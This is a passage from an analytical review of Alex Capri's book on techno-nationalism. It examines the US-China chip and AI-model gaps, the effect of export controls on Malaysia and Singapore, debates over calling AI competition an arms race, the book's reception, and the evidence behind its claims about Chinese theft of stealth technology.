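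Capri was mostly right about the chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* traces DeepSeek to High-Flyer, a Chinese investment firm that had already built computing infrastructure and hired skilled staff for AI-driven trading. The US$5.6 million figure also left out earlier research and experiments. He was less careful about distillation, describing the material as open-source ChatGPT data. ChatGPT was a closed product, and OpenAI complained that DeepSeek had broken its terms of use. Distillation also can't explain all of DeepSeek's progress, since its engineers had published improvements in efficiency.

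He also said his estimate of a 10-to-15-year lead in chips held "absent a genuine DeepSeek AI breakthrough". This condition is odd, because a more efficient model would make a lead in chips less valuable without shortening it. It might not even reduce demand for chips, because people use more AI when it gets cheaper. The shortage that CNAS describes came after DeepSeek's efficiency gains.

### A wide gap in chips and a narrow one in models

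By late 2026 China's gap with America had become much larger in chips than in models. On Bresnick's figures, Huawei's AI chips amount to less than 1 percent of its American competitors' output. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public, while the best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Epoch AI (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

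If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by roughly two-thirds every year, a developer with 1 percent of a rival's computing power would match the rival's model a little over four years later. The real delay is much shorter, so Chinese developers must have had far more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, or found ways to get the same result with less.

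They seem to have done both. They bought Nvidia chips when the rules allowed it and rented others in Southeast Asia, which was legal until November 2026, as *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) explains. Developers who follow a leader also need fewer experiments, because they know what is possible and can learn from published research and the leader's output.

The two figures also measure different things. Raschka compared the best single models, and training one takes only part of a country's computing power. Much of the rest runs models for users, so a country short of chips can have an excellent model but be unable to offer it to everyone who wants it. The three-month gap may also understate the American lead, since American companies don't put all their best models on sale. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations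 because of its hacking ability.

Capri's nexus therefore explains who can run AI on a large scale better than it explains who can build a good model. The November rule on remote access will be a harder test of his argument. If chips matter as much as he thinks, and the rule stops Chinese companies from renting them, the gap between models should widen from 2027.

### Countries in the middle

Open-weight models matter most to countries that will never build a leading model. *The Great AI Game*, a study by the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), says the main equaliser for these countries is a "rubber band" effect, in which open models catch up with the leading ones within months. The study adds that this may not last, because the leading companies are trying to protect their models from cheap imitation.

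Capri had raised the same possibility in 2025, when he wondered how far a country like Malaysia could keep building data centres without Nvidia's best chips, and how much it could run on technology like DeepSeek's. He said these countries want to avoid a "binary choice" between Washington and Beijing.

A free model still needs hardware to run on, and in Malaysia the choice of hardware remained a diplomatic problem. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that a Malaysian deputy minister had announced a national AI project using DeepSeek's technology and 3,000 units of Huawei's AI hardware. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later.

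Capri's example of a forced choice is the Emirati company G42, which chose the United States. It agreed to remove Chinese equipment, and Microsoft invested US$1.5 billion in it in 2024. G42 gained considerable access but no permanent exemption. The November 2026 rule restricted remote access and, according to Morrison Foerster, also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries, including one to which the United Arab Emirates has long belonged.

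The same rule added Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to the countries for which exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence. Morrison Foerster's lawyers note an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. Garekar describes the result as a two-tier system, in which a Singaporean data-centre company needs a licence for its chips while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. Operators will also have to check who ultimately owns their customers, in case any is a front for a Chinese parent company. Washington has said it may restrict trade more broadly with countries that tolerate evasion.

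Malaysia has a lot to lose because it has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Singapore's government promised to act against companies that broke its laws and said it was looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for its own firms. Chen (2026) argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that the US government is increasingly willing to act alone on chips, even when this harms its partners.

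Capri predicted much of this. In February 2025 he said that the Trump administration would put Malaysia, Vietnam, Singapore and Mexico "under the spotlight". But his account of a choice between two powers is a little too simple. A Malaysian company that cuts all ties with China still needs a licence that an American competitor in the same industrial park doesn't. Part of the host country's choice is now between having American-owned data centres and having fewer of them overall.

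This may be bad policy for the United States too. BIS says it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes, but the licence requirement slows adoption by local companies. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises policies based on the assumption that governments will readily give up sovereignty for access to technology that Washington controls. Chinese suppliers can't yet offer enough chips to fully exploit any resentment, but the open models are already available.

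In his February 2026 essay, Capri gives countries in the middle a more ambitious role, which is to build the international rules for AI safety that Washington and Beijing won't. He mostly means richer states, such as Britain, Germany, France, Canada and Japan, although he calls them "middle-tier", the word he used for Southeast Asia in 2025. His model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members share costs and equipment. He admits that most of these countries rely heavily on American technology companies, and he advises them to work with Silicon Valley first. The November rule shows how risky that reliance can be, since Washington could restrict the equipment a shared laboratory would need.

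### Disinformation

The nexus is much less useful against disinformation, which Capri includes in his case that technology affects social stability. Making a convincing fake photograph or voice recording takes little computing power, and open models can do it on ordinary equipment, so export controls on the best chips do almost nothing to prevent it.

In the 2023 paper, Capri treated authentication, or establishing what is genuine, as the second front of the AI race alongside semiconductors. He told the US-ASEAN Business Council that he expected some countries to divide online commerce into tiers, with less privacy and anonymity for some activities than for others. He compared this to China's Sesame Credit, which rates people by their digital records, but rejected China's authoritarian use of such ratings. A government could use the same identity checks to fight fraud or to target its critics,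 so their benefit to social stability would depend on the government.

### The dispute over the "arms race"

Capri's essay describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. But Capri also says that each country accelerates to avoid becoming the other's victim, which fits a stag hunt equally well. In a stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint to being ahead and races only because it doesn't trust the other. Reliable inspections might then be enough to keep an agreement going, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both sides would still be tempted to cheat, so the agreement would need penalties. Capri thinks both governments put leadership in AI before safety, which makes the prisoner's dilemma the better fit for now.

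Other writers object to calling AI competition an arms race at all. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School, includes contributions from the war historian Lawrence Freedman and Japan's former foreign minister Kono Taro. According to the School's summary, the contributors mainly worry that talk of an arms race can start one, whether or not the description is accurate. A government that believes its rival is racing will spend more and regulate less, and the rival will take this as proof that it must do the same. Verity Harding, one of the essayists, accepts that countries will compete over AI but objects to the military framing because it encourages nationalism and can do more harm than good.

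Some evidence supports this. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology and defence companies used the Chinese threat to argue for a larger military role for AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly US$800 million in 2021 to US$1.8 billion in 2024, though the lobbying may not have caused the increase, since China's military was also investing in AI. Capri's own example is the American AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration replaced in 2025 with a body that doesn't have "safety" in its name.

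Capri can answer part of this objection. As a realist, he would expect the two governments to compete whatever the competition was called, and his idea of a grey zone between state and firm explains why companies that sell to the military like the language of a race. In the 2026 essay, he says that the business model of Palantir, an American defence software company, is built to exploit the rivalry. But he can't treat the race as inevitable if technology is not deterministic. His chapter title "The AI Arms Race" also helps to spread the description that the Cambridge essayists want people to stop using.

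A different objection is that countries are wrong to focus on racing to invent the best model. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) stresses AI's potential as a broad source of economic growth. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses historical cases to argue that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, by spreading it through the whole economy. Germany led in the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals because it had many engineers who could use new machinery in ordinary factories. Japan later excelled in semiconductors and consumer electronics but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

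Ding's view is a problem for the technology feedback loop, because Capri's examples are mostly about governments and companies creating new technology. It is less of a problem for the nexus and may even support it. Hospitals, factories and government offices that use AI need computing power every day, while a laboratory that trains a leading model needs a great deal of it only occasionally. If spreading AI matters more than inventing it, China's chip shortage is a more serious weakness than a three-month delay in its models suggests. But a country also needs skilled people, the main subject of Ding's history, and export controls can't stop it from training engineers.

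## How the book was received and how well its evidence holds

Ding's history challenges Capri's argument, though Ding did not write about him. People who have discussed the book itself have been friendlier, and most of them were interviewing Capri.

### Hosts, a sponsor and a reviewer

Atkinson likened the book to an encyclopedia and told ITIF's listeners to keep it on the shelf as "really good reference material". He nearly called it an idiot's guide, but took that back because he finds it sophisticated. ECIPE's director, Fredrik Erixon, described it on the think tank's podcast as "a scholarly work, not a policy handbook", then asked Capri for policy advice. Capri replied in fairly general terms that governments should plan for scenarios that include war and accept that some of the ventures they subsidise will fail.

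Ted Osius, a former American ambassador to Vietnam who heads the US-ASEAN Business Council, called the book "superb" when he interviewed Capri. He liked its historical background and urged people to read the chapter on the bin Laden raid. William Reinsch and Scott Miller also interviewed Capri on their trade podcast at CSIS, a Washington think tank, in an episode titled *Techno-Nationalism with Alex Capri*. An essay published by the Asian Century Institute in November 2025 mostly restates Capri's argument with approval and reserves its criticism for the Trump administration, which it accuses of undermining American universities and alliances.

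Atkinson, Erixon and Osius all valued the book's range and clarity, and none challenged its figures or sources. Some of Capri's admirers had a stake in his ideas. Atkinson had supplied the phrase "innovation mercantilism", and the Hinrich Foundation had sponsored much of the research. Its programme director, Chuin Wei Yap, who praised the book in the Foundation's launch notice, had been Capri's commissioning editor since July 2022. The Foundation co-hosted the launch with the business school where Capri teaches. The praise may still be sincere, but it is weak evidence that the book's argument is right.

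The book has also had a scholarly review. Robert Huggins (2025), an economic geographer, wrote about it for the journal *Regional Studies*.

### Atkinson's fight and Capri's coexistence

Atkinson disagreed with Capri about where the rivalry is heading. He asked whether China wants to dominate the world's advanced industries or would be content to be strong and self-sufficient alongside the United States. Capri said that Xi wants China to lead the world in strategic technologies as well as be self-sufficient, but he left open whether it wants to dominate. Atkinson thought the two powers were in a fight to the death.

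He said one way out was for each side to protect its own market, the West for Boeing and Airbus and China for Comac, its state-owned aircraft maker. The example suggests why he thinks the contest is so severe. Developing an airliner costs billions of dollars before the first sale, so a manufacturer needs a very large market to recover the money and pay for the next model. An order that Comac wins also weakens Boeing's ability to compete later. Atkinson added that his biggest fear was that allies whom Washington neglects might move closer to China.

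Capri argues that the United States and China can coexist because, in his layers of trade, most goods have little strategic value and both countries gain from exchanging them. He also doubts that American neglect will lead US allies to side with China. He said Europeans will keep trading with China but see it as a security threat, partly because of its links with Russia during the war in Ukraine.

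Atkinson and Capri disagree less than their language suggests. Atkinson's condition for avoiding a fight to the finish is a partial bifurcation, which Capri predicts. They disagree about whether the rivalry would settle down afterwards, and the difficulty seems to be third countries. Even with protected home markets, Boeing, Airbus and Comac would still compete for orders in Indonesia or Brazil, each backed by a government.

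Aircraft also provide some evidence for Capri. Comac's main airliner, the C919, uses engines from a French-American joint venture. Washington suspended some exports to Comac in May 2025, after China had restricted rare earths, and lifted the suspension in July as part of a truce. Each government had restricted something the other needed, and both backed down. But such a truce lasts only while the two countries depend on each other, and both governments are trying to end that dependence.

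### Memoir, history and very large numbers

Capri draws on several kinds of evidence, some more reliable than others. His memories of boardrooms in the early 2000s are useful for understanding what foreign companies knew about China's plans and why they invested anyway, but much less useful for understanding what Chinese leaders intended. The historical chapters cover several centuries, so they have to rely on other people's research and on Capri's choice of examples.

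Some details are wrong. In the introduction, Capri puts "almost 40 years" between the Apollo Moon landings and China's first crewed spaceflight. Yang Liwei went into orbit in October 2003, 34 years after Apollo 11 landed in July 1969 and only about 31 years after the last landing. Speaking to ITIF, Capri also placed the Smoot–Hawley tariff in the 1920s, although President Hoover signed it in 1930. Neither error affects his argument, but they suggest that a reader who uses the book for reference, as Atkinson recommends, should check its dates and figures.

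The largest figures are harder to check. Capri estimates that US$6 trillion of capital went into China, or US$10 trillion including technology transfer and theft. The first figure is plausible if it covers all foreign capital, since China's foreign-exchange regulator put the country's total liabilities to foreigners at about US$6.7 trillion at the end of 2023. Only a little over half of that was direct investment, such as factories, so the estimate would be much too high if it covered only investment by the companies Capri used to advise.

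The other US$4 trillion has no market price, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. In 2013 an American commission on intellectual property estimated that theft cost the country around US$300 billion a year. According to eWeek's *Chinese Hackers Access U.S. Weapons Systems' Design Plans*, the commission attributed 50 to 80 percent of the theft to China. At that rate, China's share over twenty years would be between US$3 trillion and US$4.8 trillion.

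Even so, the US$10 trillion figure doesn't mean very much. What an American company loses through theft can be far more or far less than what a Chinese company gains. Foreign investors still own their factories in China and have earned profits from them, whereas the victim of a theft gets nothing in return. The total may also count some technology twice, if the value of a joint-venture investment already includes the technology the company brought to it. The figure is best read as a claim that the transfer was enormous.

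### The helicopter and the F-35

Capri's account of Chinese espionage is the best place to test his evidence because he makes strong claims that can be checked against a good public record. He told Osius that he uses stealth technology in the book to show how China stole American military secrets. His account begins with Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret design office, and the decades and billions of dollars spent making aircraft hard to detect by radar. In May 2011 American commandos flew modified Black Hawk helicopters to Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, and one of the helicopters crashed. Capri said the Chinese used Pakistani contacts and "were able to get their hands on the tail section", which gave them "a treasure trove of materials and secrets".

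Press reports at the time were more cautious. Memmott (2011), in *Reports*, a summary for the American broadcaster NPR, quotes the *Financial Times* as saying that Pakistan had let Chinese engineers photograph the wreck and take samples. *The New York Times* said only that Pakistan had "probably" let them examine it. Its sources had no definitive proof and relied mostly on intercepted conversations in which Pakistani officials discussed inviting the Chinese. According to the Deccan Herald's account of the same story, American spy agencies thought it "likely" that the engineers had taken detailed photographs of the tail, which had a radar-evading coating.

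A senior Pakistani official called the reports speculation, according to DW's *'stealth' technology* (2011), and China's defence ministry rejected them in a single sentence, as RFE/RL reported. Both governments could be expected to deny the reports whether or not they were true. More importantly, none of the reports describes anything China learned from the wreck. The commandos had reportedly destroyed the most sensitive equipment, and Pakistan agreed to return the remains about two weeks after the raid. Chinese engineers probably did visit the wreck, but the claim that it was a "treasure trove" is a guess.

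Capri's claims about hacking have more support, though he overstates them too. He told Osius that "The entire F-35 program has now been transmitted over to the Chinese", along with the Patriot missile system, and that many weapons "were literally cloned". Breaking Defense's *Top Official Admits F-35 Stealth Fighter Secrets Stolen* (2013) reported that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told senators he was confident that classified data on the F-35, the main American stealth fighter, was safe but "not at all confident" about the unclassified data. Kendall said the theft cut the time and money adversaries needed for "doing their own designs".

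The scale of the theft became clearer in January 2015, when *Der Spiegel* published documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency. They said China had stolen "many terabytes" of data about the jet, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says classified data on U.S. F-35 jet fighter program remains secure*. The F-35 programme office replied that this was a known incident from 2010 in which only non-classified data was lost. The leaked slide doesn't settle whether classified data was stolen. Its markings show how secret each statement on the slide is, as The Conversation's *Hacking the secrets of Australia's Joint Strike Fighter* points out, but don't show how secret the stolen files were.

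Capri also had grounds for mentioning the Patriot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in 2013 of "staggering losses of system design information". The public version of its report did not identify a culprit, but officials told *The Washington Post* that China was responsible. The newspaper's list of compromised systems included the Patriot.

The best evidence of how such thefts worked comes from the criminal case against Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman. He faced charges over a scheme to steal plans for the F-22 and F-35 fighters and the C-17 transport plane, according to *Chinese national admits hacking US defense firms* (2016). He pleaded guilty to conspiring with two people in China between 2008 and 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors'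 Systems Sentenced* identifies his partners as Chinese military officers. One of them would break into a contractor's network and email Su a list of its files. Su chose which to steal and translated some of them into Chinese, and the group reported the results to the Chinese army's general staff. Su also hoped to profit from selling the data.

This confirms the main point of Capri's account, that the Chinese military took part in stealing American aircraft designs. But Su picked files out of long lists over more than five years, which falls short of transferring an entire programme. "Cloned" is also too strong for the F-35. China's closest equivalent, the J-35, looks similar but has two engines where the F-35 has one. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that stolen plans help an imitator less than they once did, because modern weapons are so complex and much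 of the knowledge needed to build them lies in engineers' experience. Kendall's description, in which theft makes a rival's own designs cheaper and quicker, fits the record better.

In an interview, Capri named WikiLeaks as his best source and called it "an absolute goldmine". He described hundreds of thousands of government memos, which sound like the American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks began to publish in 2010. Those cables discuss Chinese hacking and are good evidence for his claim that officials had long known about it. But the latest of them date from February 2010, more than a year before the bin Laden raid, so they can't support the helicopter story. Snowden leaked the documents about "many terabytes" of F-35 data. The chapter itself may distinguish its sources more carefully than Capri did in the interview.

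### Does national invention make a country rich?

The historian David Edgerton made a more basic objection long before Capri's book appeared. In *The Contradictions of Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism* (Edgerton, 2007), he treats techno-nationalism as an ideology and denies that it describes how technology works in the world. He gives his evidence in *Nations*, a chapter of his book *The Shock of the Old* (Edgerton, 2008), where he argues that countries that invent a lot have not generally grown faster than others, contrary to the techno-nationalist assumption that a country prospers according to how much it invents.

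His favourite case is Italy, which overtook Britain in output per head in the 1980s while spending much less on research and development. Spain was also among Europe's fastest-growing economies in the 1980s and 1990s, despite spending less than 1 percent of its GDP on research. The Soviet Union had the world's largest research workforce by about 1970 but is remembered for contributing almost nothing new to modern industry.

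Edgerton's explanation is that countries get most of their technology from abroad. Germans invented the motor car, but the United States dominated car production by 1914. The Wright brothers flew first, but Britain, France and Germany had much larger air fleets than the United States when the First World War began. He argues that innovation may well drive global economic growth without determining which countries grow.

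This pattern arises partly because poor countries can grow quickly by copying, while rich ones have less left to copy and must do more research to grow at all. Comparing the two groups therefore makes research look less useful than it is. Italy has also become a worse example since Edgerton wrote. Its output per head barely grew in the two decades after 2000, though low research spending is only one possible reason.

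Capri has a stronger reply, which is that his book is mostly about power, while Edgerton is writing about growth. Italy could buy or license the technology it needed because its suppliers were friendly. A country can't count on buying advanced weapons, or the chips that guide them, from the rival it may have to fight. Edgerton's evidence even makes export controls look more dangerous to their targets, since a country that gets most of its technology from abroad has a lot to lose when others stop selling.

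The Soviet case limits that reply. Edgerton cites a count of 75 major technologies used in the Soviet Union. Only five were Soviet in origin and ten were partly so. The other 60 came from abroad, some before the West's Cold War embargo and some in spite of it. Capri's espionage stories also describe a country acquiring what others invented. If they are accurate, they support Edgerton's claim that technology crosses borders and weaken the idea that a government can keep its lead through secrecy.

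Governments that dislike techno-nationalism may still feel they have to practise it. Van Manen, Gehrke and colleagues (2021), in *Taming Techno-Nationalism*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, define the term almost exactly as Capri does and treat it as a harm that both China and the United States inflict on Europe. Yet they advise the Dutch government to block unwanted foreign takeovers, exclude repeat offenders from public contracts and consider subsidies for an Intel chip factory in the region.
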